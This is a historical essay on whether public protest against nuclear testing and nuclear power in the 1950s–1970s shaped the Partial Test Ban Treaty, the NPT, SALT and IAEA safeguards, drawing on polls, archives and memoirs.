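# Public opposition to nuclear technology in the 1960s and 1970s and its effect on arms control and nonproliferation

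## Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the agreements in question

From the late 1950s to the early 1980s, large numbers of people protested against nuclear technology, most visibly in North America, Western Europe and Japan. They marched first against nuclear tests, later against missile defences and nuclear power stations, and by 1982 against the arms race as a whole. Over the same years, governments concluded the first agreements limiting nuclear weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons renounced them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union led to agreements in 1972 and 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also extended its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to try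 to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

One account holds that a public backlash in the 1960s and 1970s brought about SALT and stronger IAEA safeguards. The historian Lawrence Wittner (2013) makes the strongest claim about the weapons agreements. His *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* credits "a massive grassroots movement" with acts of restraint that include the test ban and the SALT treaties. New Kontinent's *We need a new peace movement to prevent nuclear war* briefly makes a similar claim about SALT, stating that campaigns against antiballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles or their warheads, pressured President Nixon to negotiate. An encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear Protest Movements*, claims only that protest "contributed substantially" to the first treaties.

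Wittner's evidence is uneven, though. He quotes officials at length on the test ban, then skips to the Reagan administration of the 1980s. He offers no comparable testimony on the SALT agreement of 1972, and his opening list of restraints omits both the NPT and safeguards.

The claim has recently been used in arguments about artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA, an agency set up by governments, as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, urges opponents of the AI companies to learn instead from a mass movement, the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. How much the movements influenced the agencies and treaties is disputed.

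### How bombs and reactors share their materials

Reactors and bombs both run on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. A power station holds this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to drive turbines, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled in about a millionth of a second. Both start with uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946, a US government study of how to bring atomic energy under international control, described this as a helpful limit on the problem, since nobody could make atomic explosives or power from clay or iron.

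Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. It cannot be used to make a bomb unless it is enriched, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon usually takes around 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, and most of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon is already done by the time it reaches the level a power reactor needs.

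A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but builds up inside a uranium-fuelled reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically. Its owner can then use it in fresh fuel or in a bomb. A bomb needs little material. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more.

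*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Its drafters concluded unanimously that inspection alone would never give security. The report cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. The inspectors would have to know as much as the operators, and rival nations would still suspect each other. The drafters therefore did not want national governments to produce bomb material, even for peaceful ends.

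Governments kept their own nuclear programmes and in 1957 set up the IAEA, which later inspected some of them. The agency was also meant to promote atomic energy. Its principal objective, according to the glossary IAEA (2022), is "to accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy contributes to peace, health and prosperity. The first inspection guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Going by the anniversaries in the preface to the IAEA's *Glosario de salvaguardias del OIEA*, the first inspection took place in 1962, and the first full-scope safeguards agreements under the NPT, which cover all the nuclear material in a state, date from 1972.

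The same metal feeds both industries, which gave people two separate reasons for alarm. Opponents of weapons feared war and fallout, the radioactive material that wind and rain spread after an open-air explosion, while opponents of power stations feared an accident nearby. Experts contributed to the fear of accidents. The National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) reports that in the mid-1960s an official advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that a meltdown in one of the larger new plants could release radioactivity past the containment. The US Atomic Energy Commission then had to admit that a disaster was possible, if unlikely, and public trust fell. The two groups of opponents overlapped, and Wittner thinks that contamination from power plants helped revive protest against weapons in the late 1970s.

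Neither alarm leads directly to stronger safeguards, however. When a town stops a reactor, inspectors have one fewer facility to check but gain no new powers. To credit protest with strengthening safeguards, one has to show how pressure on an electricity company or a licensing board led to decisions at the IAEA.

### Arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation

Most weapons protesters wanted disarmament, meaning fewer nuclear weapons and eventually none. The superpowers mostly signed arms control agreements, which limit the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons but can leave the arsenals in place. For example, the sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that after 1963 the superpowers tested underground and the number of tests went up. He adds that established arms control has helped protect the arms race from political movements, because leaders can tell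 their critics that they are already pursuing the same goal through negotiation.

Nonproliferation has a different aim, which is to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it can succeed while existing arsenals grow. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that all but ten states are bound by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of those ten are the nuclear powers that the NPT recognises and allows to keep their weapons.

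The agreements are also verified differently. Under nonproliferation treaties, Baker explains, international inspectors enter civil plants and measure the nuclear material, because a state could turn it into weapons. For SALT, the two superpowers relied on national technical means, the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses to check compliance without entering the other's territory. Missile silos are easy to see from orbit, so a limit on launchers did not require on-site inspection. Reconnaissance satellites came into service only in the 1960s, which may be one reason for SALT's timing, independent of the protests.

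Parity, the rough equality of American and Soviet long-range forces, also gave both countries a motive to discuss limits. The United States had a large lead in the early 1960s, but by the end of the decade the Soviet Union was building land-based missiles fast enough to erase it, as the historian James Cameron (2020) describes in *What History Can Teach*. Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet build-up before it went further, while Moscow hoped to turn its new strength into diplomatic standing.

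Détente, the easing of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, made agreements easier to reach and also calmed the public. Wittner lists growing détente among the reasons weapons protest faded after the mid-1960s, along with the test ban itself and the Vietnam War, which took up activists' time. If better relations produced both the treaties and the decline in protest, then the level of protest at a given time is weak evidence of whether it affected arms control.

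### Protest waves and agreements by date

| Years | Main protest | Agreements and related decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s to 1963 | Against fallout from weapons tests | Testing moratorium, 1958 to 1961; PTBT, 1963 |
| 1967 to 1969 | Against missile defence in the United States | NPT, 1968; opening of SALT, 1969 |
| 1970s | Against nuclear power stations | SALT I, including the ABM Treaty, 1972; first full-scope safeguards agreements under the NPT, 1972; list of exports requiring safeguards, 1974; SALT II, 1979 |
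| From 1980 | For a nuclear freeze, a halt by both superpowers to testing, production and deployment | Treaty removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, 1987 |

Antinuclear protest and arms control agreements coincided most closely in 1963 and less closely afterward. SALT I coincided with campaigns against nuclear power stations rather than missiles. Historians sympathetic to the movement also describe a lull in disarmament activism. Wittner's *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78* (2003) calls the disarmament campaign dormant by the early 1970s. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes cycles of activism and apparent passivity among Americans, with a passive period from 1963 to the late 1970s.

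So the case that protest caused SALT has to rest largely on the shorter American campaign against missile defence. That campaign is not among the three great surges of protest that Wittner identifies, in the late 1940s, around 1960, and from the late 1970s into the 1980s.

### Four tests and four kinds of influence

Protests may have had no influence on a treaty that followed them. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence: whether the pressure came before the decision, whether decision-makers cited it in their own records, whether another explanation could account for the decision by itself, and whether the result resembles what protesters asked for.

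Timing is easy to misjudge, though it seems the simplest test of whether protest influenced an agreement. The relevant date is when a government decided to seek the agreement, which may be years before the signing. A lack of protest at the signing is weak evidence that protest had no effect because, as Meyer argues, protest tends to subside once institutions seem to be handling the problem. Policy changes such as new weapons and broken-off talks also provoke protest, so a wave of demonstrations can result from the same policy shift that later produces a treaty.

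The influence of protest is hard to trace in records because politicians rarely credit protesters, least of all on national security. Meyer concludes that memoirs and interviews yield little evidence of influence, and he prefers to infer it from policy changes that are hard to explain otherwise. That seems too pessimistic about private papers. Eisenhower's complaint to his weapons scientists in 1957 about the state of world opinion was a reluctant admission, and it deserves much more weight than the absence of such remarks from the files.

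The claim that public opposition shaped these agreements is most vulnerable to rival explanations. Cameron explains the test ban, the NPT and SALT I largely as superpower responses to the unsettled future of Germany, the spread of nuclear technology to new states, and unrest in both blocs over the costs of the Cold War. The first two causes have little to do with protest, but the unrest is harder to classify because it includes the American public. Cameron holds that the domestic crisis over Vietnam had the most direct impact on Nixon's approach to arms control. If so, public anger influenced SALT, but that anger was mostly about something other than nuclear weapons. For safeguards and export controls, the obvious rival explanation is India's 1974 nuclear test, which Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* presents as pivotal in galvanising governments. Even a sufficient rival explanation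 does not prove that protest had no effect, since two causes can each be enough to produce the same outcome. Historians can judge the effect of protest only by reconstructing what would probably have happened without it.

Protesters nearly always failed if success means getting everything they asked for. Meyer notes that even the most influential movements asked for far more than they got, and that they seldom agreed on what they were asking for. Some opponents of ABMs wanted to preserve deterrence by keeping both sides vulnerable to retaliation, while others saw the campaign as a step towards ending the arms race. The ABM Treaty satisfied the first group but disappointed the second. A fairer test is whether policy moved in the protesters' direction on the issue they had raised. By that test, a missile treaty that followed a movement against power stations would still not count as a success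 for the movement.

A movement may also affect only one stage of policy. It can push a government into talks, alter the terms, help or hinder ratification, or change which weapons the government builds. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) finds that American protest could do a good deal to put arms control on the agenda but very little to shape the details once serious bargaining began. The freeze movement never won a freeze, but by his account it led the Reagan administration to start negotiating sooner than planned. His earlier statistical work in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) likewise found that protest was a significant source of US decisions to seek strategic arms talks, though this finding does not show that protest influenced the content of treaties.

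Ratification gives organised groups on both sides another chance to influence a treaty. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the US Senate, so opponents can block it with a little over a third. The Senate never ratified SALT II.

Domestic weapons programmes are decided separately, through budgets, and public pressure on them can both hinder and help arms control. Nixon wanted money for missile defence partly so that he would have something to trade with Moscow. Cameron records that the funding survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969. By coming so close to ending the programme, opponents reduced its value in negotiations. They also showed the White House that Congress might not pay for the next weapon either, which made a deal with the Soviet Union look more attractive.

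## Fallout protests and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Protesters can claim more credit for the Partial Test Ban Treaty than for any later nuclear agreement. They had campaigned against testing for years before the governments signed, officials worried about them in private, and the treaty banned the kind of test that had alarmed people most. But the protesters had wanted an end to all tests, and the treaty still allowed underground ones. Any explanation has to cover both why three governments agreed to a ban and why they settled for a partial one.

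### Fallout as a health question

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A military analysis from that May, reproduced in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), estimated that a bomb of this size contaminated some 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger human life. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died later that year. Earlier explosions had drawn little attention. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) recounts that after Bravo the Indian prime minister called for a test ban, the Pope warned about fallout at Easter, and the White House received many letters asking for a halt to testing.

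Few people would ever be near a test, so the lasting worry was about food. Strontium-90, a fission product, behaves chemically much like calcium. It falls on pasture, cows eat it, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth, where it gives off radiation for decades. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, denied that testing harmed health, but its internal studies, according to Burr and Montford, raised questions about strontium-90 in the food supply. Fallout turned up in milk and wheat from the country's northern states in 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Around the same time, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth, eventually hundreds of thousands of them. Children born later in the 1950s had more strontium-90 in their teeth than those born earlier.

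Scientists disagreed about how many people fallout would kill. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling predicted that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects, according to Wittner's anniversary article in Foreign Policy In Focus. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an agreement to stop testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Estimates like his assume that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk, which adds up to a large number of cases across the world's population. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked the fallout of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. Because it covers only American cancer deaths, that figure neither confirms nor refutes Pauling's. In both estimates the risk to each person is too small for anyone to have attributed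 a particular case to fallout.

### SANE, the Aldermaston marches and Women Strike for Peace

In June 1957, 27 prominent Americans met in New York to discuss the hazards of fallout, including strontium-90 in milk. By autumn the group had become the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*, wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which called on all countries to suspend nuclear testing immediately. By the summer of 1958, SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. That made it the largest peace group in the United States, as History News Network notes, though it was still tiny by the standards of American politics. SANE held its first demonstrations in 1959 and drew 20,000 people to a New York rally in 1960.

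Senator James Eastland, who chaired a subcommittee on internal security, then accused SANE of harbouring communists, based on secret hearings. SANE's political director told The Harvard Crimson that the matter was already settled, because the national committee had revoked the charters of its New York groups and set up new groups.

Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, had the more radical aim of getting Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its supporters marched each Easter between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, about fifty miles away. Wittner puts the marches at "as many as 150,000" people at their height. That count is generous, since far more people joined the closing rally in London than walked for four days. The British protests made an impression on American officials. Alexander Akalovsky, who took part in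 the test ban talks, recalled big demonstrations in 1958, mainly in England and less so in the United States. His interview was collected by ADST, an association that records the memories of US diplomats.

Women Strike for Peace followed on 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, when American women left their homes and jobs for a day to demand an end to the arms race. The figure of 50,000 participants in about sixty cities comes only from the organisers. Even the highest counts of protesters are small compared with the electorate. Surveys that Graham collected suggest that fewer than one American in ten has ever taken part in a mass demonstration of any kind. If the movement had influence, much of it came from officials' beliefs about whom the marchers represented.

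### The moratorium of 1958

Eisenhower saw the attraction of a pause in testing within weeks of Bravo. In May 1954 he complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the AEC and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and in June he decided against a test ban. For the next two years the administration answered the outcry mostly with publicity, including a half-hour film of an H-bomb test on prime-time television. The delay suggests that fear of fallout alone was not enough to move the government, since the fear was already there in 1954 and the policy did not change until 1957 or 1958.

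By then the United States had learned to test underground, so ending atmospheric tests would hinder its weapons program less. Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman and the strongest defender of testing, left in mid-1958. Eisenhower also had new scientific advisers, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that inspectors and monitoring stations could police a ban. Burr and Montford note that the panel also expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958. A ban would preserve that lead, so there was a military argument for stopping tests, separate from public health.

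At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests unilaterally. The next month, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked a panel of advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He warned that the country could lose allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain if it refused to act. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same. He told Strauss that the AEC's position offered no prospect except an endless arms race. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three powers had hurried through a last round of tests.

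Dulles's private remarks are some of the best evidence that public opinion influenced the treaty, but he was mostly talking about opinion abroad. Graham cites two earlier scholars who also concluded that foreign rather than American opinion had persuaded the State Department to accept a moratorium. Marchers in Britain and Japan may therefore have mattered more than SANE did, and Soviet diplomats, who knew how to exploit the issue, may have mattered as much as either.

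### What Americans told the pollsters

Graham poses the most serious challenge to the idea that fallout produced the treaty. Drawing on 42 national and 18 state polls, he argues that Americans held two steady opinions, which campaigners and historians have conflated. Most wanted their country to keep testing as long as the Soviets might, and most also favored an agreement under which both sides stopped.

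The wording of the questions supports his point. In the table, the Gallup results for 1957, 1958 and August 1963 come from a compilation by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, and the 1961 result comes from the JFK Library. The other two results come from a newspaper column by the pollster Harris (1963), *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*.

| Date | Question | Result |
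|---|---|---|
| April 1957 | Should the US stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, stop? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| April 1958 | Should the US stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| July 1961 | Should the US resume testing? | About two to one in favour |
| July 1963 | Do you favour a test ban agreement with the Soviet Union? | 73% in favour (26% with conditions), 17% against |
| July 1963 | Was Kennedy right to resume testing after the Soviets did? | 82% yes, 10% no |
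| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the partial ban? | 61% yes, 18% no |

Fallout ranked low among the public's reasons for wanting a treaty. In Harris's survey only 10 per cent mentioned it, and in the polls that Graham assembled the share was usually between 10 and 20 per cent. Few mentioned it because most Americans thought of it as a danger for the future, not because they were ignorant of it. The proportion who could describe fallout in some detail rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, the steepest rise Graham found on any nuclear subject.

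Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, hurt his campaign by proposing an end to H-bomb tests. He made the proposal partly at Cousins's urging and did not make clear that the Soviets would have to stop as well. Eisenhower, who had seen confidential polls, attacked the plan as one-sided. Most of the people who wrote to Stevenson and the White House about the proposal supported it, but polls showed more opposition than support. Histories of the treaty often use mail counts to gauge public feeling, though these counts show how strongly a committed minority feels.

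Graham blames the campaigners for the treaty's limits. He suggests that if they had talked about a mutual ban from the start, Kennedy would have known how much support he had and might have held out for a complete ban. This seems unfair to SANE, whose first advertisement did ask every country to stop, and it understates the importance of the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors. The polls also do not rule out an effect from protest, since someone who first heard of a test ban from a campaign about milk could easily come to support it for fear of war. Graham also accepts that public alarm directly produced some changes, such as scientific studies of fallout and the transfer of responsibility for radiation safety away from the AEC in 1959.

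### The Soviet resumption and the Cuban missile crisis

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, by starting a new series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at more than 50 megatons. Kennedy resumed underground tests within about two weeks but waited until 25 April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. According to Wittner, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had warned him of a "serious political reaction". Majority opinion at home cannot explain the delay, because Americans had favoured testing by two to one even before the Soviets resumed. Opinion abroad might explain it, or pressure from an organised minority, or Kennedy's own dislike of testing, which he had opposed since 1956.

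That September the Americans and the British also offered the Soviets a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Graham considers the offer pure public diplomacy, made in the expectation that the Soviets would refuse, and they quickly did. The United States and the Soviet Union together exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The crisis is the most obvious alternative to protest as an explanation for the treaty. Afterward, both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to reduce the danger, and they took up the test ban again in private letters. James Goodby, a US diplomat who worked on the negotiations, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that there was clearly a lot to the usual theory that the two men had looked "down the atomic barrel" and wanted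 to do something about it.

But the missile crisis explains the treaty's timing better than its content. Goodby and his colleague Thomas Pickering had drafted a treaty banning all but underground tests in the summer of 1962. The United States proposed it on 27 August, seven weeks before the missiles were discovered, but the Soviets showed no interest at the time. The crisis did not create the public demand for a ban either. Graham finds that it made people more afraid of war but left opinion on a test ban roughly unchanged. It did make Kennedy and Khrushchev look for an agreement. A test ban was the one they could reach, after campaigners, neutral governments and their own diplomats had kept the issue under discussion for years.

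### Inspections, and Cousins's visits to Khrushchev

Verification was the main obstacle. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test by sampling the fallout that drifts from it, but the tremor from an underground test can be mistaken for an earthquake. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts had agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Within months the Americans announced that new data made underground tests look much harder to tell from earthquakes. Burr and Montford explain that the data were misleading because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and that secrecy kept the mistake hidden for several years.

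The United States therefore insisted on sending inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor. It first asked for 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Cousins entered this dispute after Pope John XXIII asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. He called on Kennedy in November 1962 before leaving, and Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the Americans sincerely wanted a treaty. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes the talks that followed. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about the test ban. Khrushchev believed that the Americans would settle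 for two to four inspections and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt cheated. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours with him at his country retreat. By the end Khrushchev had accepted Kennedy's word that the disagreement over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding", and said that the next move was up to the president.

Cousins went back to Kennedy and urged him to make a dramatic speech calling for an end to the Cold War. He supplied a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen used to prepare the final text. Speaking at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and a halt to American tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called it the best speech by a president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet press printed it in full.

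Wittner relies largely on Cousins's own memoir for the conversations with Khrushchev, but two insiders support the view that Cousins made a difference. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC under Kennedy, wrote that the April meeting "helped to make history", and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech by itself. In his ADST interview, Goodby instead credits the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, whom Kennedy admired and through whom Goodby used to pass ideas to the president. Goodby also says the pledge to stop atmospheric tests was his own idea.

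The participants each remember their own part best, but their accounts do not really conflict. Cousins probably did help rescue the talks in the spring of 1963, though as a private messenger whom both leaders were willing to hear rather than through mass pressure. Leading SANE was part of what made him worth hearing. Macmillan may be a second link between the protests and the treaty, since the largest marches in the West took place in Britain. Goodby does not say why Macmillan cared so much about a ban.

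### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July 1963 and took less than two weeks. Khrushchev still would not accept enough inspections for a complete ban, so the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, concentrated on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed a complete ban, and a private count that spring had found it ten votes short in the Senate.

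Both superpowers also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Burr and Montford show that his advisers considered military action against the Chinese programme and that he told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev on joint action. Khrushchev did not respond, but he had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. He feared a West German bomb, and he was quarrelling openly with the Chinese, whom a popular treaty would isolate. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* trace the concern about new nuclear states through American discussions of a test ban from the 1950s onwards.

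Kennedy wanted a test ban in large part to hinder China's nuclear program, but the partial ban he got was poorly suited to that purpose because a new nuclear power could still develop weapons underground, at greater expense. Some of his advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would stop anybody, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over verification, but each could monitor the three environments in the treaty without inspectors. That made a partial ban possible but does not explain why governments wanted one. The ban did solve the problem of fallout almost completely, and it is hard to see why governments would have pursued it if fallout had not been a public issue.

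In January 1959 John McCone, who ran the weapons programme as Strauss's successor at the AEC, proposed banning atmospheric tests but allowing underground ones. Dulles rejected the proposal because he thought the world would blame the United States for wrecking the talks. Eisenhower offered the Soviets a version of it that April, and they rejected it. At that stage, world opinion kept the United States committed to a complete ban, and a partial ban was a fallback for people who wanted to keep testing. The protesters got cleaner air in 1963 on terms similar to those McCone had proposed four years earlier.

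Several of the officials involved later gave public pressure the main credit. Wittner quotes Seaborg, who attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world, and Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who agreed that world opinion was the chief cause. Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser, credited SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling. These accounts agree with Dulles's private statements in 1958, but they deserve less weight because they are recollections and Wiesner himself favoured a ban. Most plausibly, opposition to fallout, much of it foreign, put a test ban on the agenda in the late 1950s and made it politically difficult to drop. Cuba and the break with China then persuaded the two leaders to reach an agreement, while the inspection dispute and the Senate determined how much it covered.

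### The campaign for Senate consent

Kennedy needed 67 Senate votes for the treaty. On 30 July 1963 a group of his senior officials met to plan for ratification, and all agreed that it was important to give the Senate the military's views, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*. The Joint Chiefs gave their approval on condition that the United States keep up an active programme of underground tests, stay ready to resume atmospheric ones, and improve its monitoring of the Soviets.

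Kennedy also set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, with Cousins as its organiser. The Miller Center's *Meetings* describes a White House recording of 7 August in which Kennedy thanks the committee's members for their help and goes over their advertising plans. Cousins lobbied congressional leaders and held a televised debate with the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known opponent. The Senate gave its consent to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

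Wittner attributes this result to the committee, lobbying by the administration, and the strength of antinuclear feeling. On 29 July, before the treaty was signed, officials were already predicting 80 to 83 votes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. They may have been exaggerating their chances, but the forecast was very close to the actual vote. If it was honest, the summer campaign protected a majority that already existed, which makes the committee look less important.

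Graham points out that 23 senators regularly voted against Kennedy on related issues, so another dozen could have defeated the treaty. He thinks that summer's polls convinced potential opponents that they had nothing to gain from a fight. The years of campaigning probably did matter here, because they had made the subject familiar. It probably also helped that the treaty was mutual, because Americans had been telling pollsters since the mid-1950s that they wanted a mutual agreement.

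### Testing before and after the treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, by Burr and Montford's count, and none after signing the treaty in August 1963. France and China refused to sign and conducted atmospheric tests after the treaty, including 23 by China between 1964 and 1980. Even so, the treaty stopped the tests that produced most of the world's fallout, and Burr and Montford call it a significant success for public health.

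The treaty did nothing to slow the arms race. The superpowers continued testing underground for about three decades. By the usual tallies, the United States held roughly 1,000 tests, about four fifths of them underground, and the Soviet Union held roughly 700, about two thirds underground. Radioactive gas and particles sometimes escaped from the underground tests and crossed borders. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) shows that the two governments tacitly agreed to keep their complaints about this secret. Once the visible hazard was mostly gone, protest against testing in the northern hemisphere faded.

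### Amchitka and the French tests in the Pacific

Testing became a public issue again around 1970 because the United States had chosen Amchitka, an island off Alaska, for underground explosions too large for Nevada. Opponents in Canada and Alaska feared earthquakes, tidal waves and leaks. In September 1971 a small group from Vancouver sailed towards the island in a chartered fishing boat they named *Greenpeace*, but they never reached it. The US Supreme Court declined by four votes to three to stop the test, and on 6 November the Atomic Energy Commission set off a bomb of about five megatons. The commission abandoned the site the following year, and the protests may well have contributed to that decision.

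France was the larger target. It had moved its nuclear tests from Algeria to the atolls of French Polynesia in 1966 and was still conducting them in the atmosphere, upwind of several Pacific countries. Burr and Montford count 50 such tests in the South Pacific, though other tallies are slightly lower. The United States had signed the treaty but did not join the protests, and the Pentagon monitored the French explosions to learn about their effects. According to the National Security Archive (2013), State Department officials objected that this came close to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger overruled them.

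In Australia and New Zealand, by contrast, the governments joined the protests. Trade unions boycotted French ships and goods. In 1972 the Canadian David McTaggart sailed a Greenpeace yacht into the test zone, where a French naval vessel rammed it. After Labour governments took office in both countries at the end of that year, New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test site with a cabinet minister on board. In May 1973 both countries took France to the International Court of Justice.

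In June 1973 the International Court of Justice voted eight to six to issue an interim order telling France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australia or New Zealand. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and tested again that summer and the next. But in June 1974 the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground once that year's series was over. The court ruled in December that this public promise was binding and that it had nothing left to decide.

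France had technical reasons to be confident about testing underground, since it had already done so in Algeria. Protest and litigation had made open-air tests diplomatically difficult, and France gave up these tests, which spread fallout over its neighbours, but continued testing underground, much as the superpowers had done in 1963. Its first underground test in the Pacific followed in 1975, and it continued testing beneath the atolls until 1996.

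## The decline of protest after 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968, when few people were marching against nuclear weapons. This timing counts against the view that mass protest produced nuclear arms control, but only if protest really had collapsed. The reasons for the collapse also matter, given Meyer's point that people stop protesting when governments seem to be dealing with a problem.

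### How far protest fell

In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, according to Boyer, and the subject soon disappeared from the list. When Gallup asked people in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. Because people answering such questions choose among their worries, a new war could reduce the share who named nuclear war even if they feared it as much as before.

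The protest organisations also shrank. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, and in early 1962 it held what *Nuclear Protest Movements* calls the largest disarmament vigil at the White House up to that time. Only 25 delegates came to its convention in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. SANE survived but lost members. The reference publisher EBSCO says the test ban accelerated a decline that was already under way. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

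In Britain, CND's Easter marches peaked in 1961 and 1962. The 1964 march lasted a single day, partly because the organisers were exhausted. A national demonstration that year at Faslane, a naval base in Scotland, drew 700 people, according to *Eight Years of CND* (Vanni, 1966), a hostile article by a socialist who thought the campaign had always been hopeless. CND began to enrol national members only in the mid-1960s. It had about 1,500 in 1967 and between 2,000 and 3,300 for most of the next decade. Comparing these figures with the earlier crowds exaggerates the decline, because most marchers had belonged only to a local branch or to none.

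The movement was still spreading elsewhere after it had begun to decline in Britain and the United States. Easter marches drew an estimated 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 and half a million in 20 countries in 1964. Within a few more years, the movement had faded almost everywhere.

### Boyer's explanations

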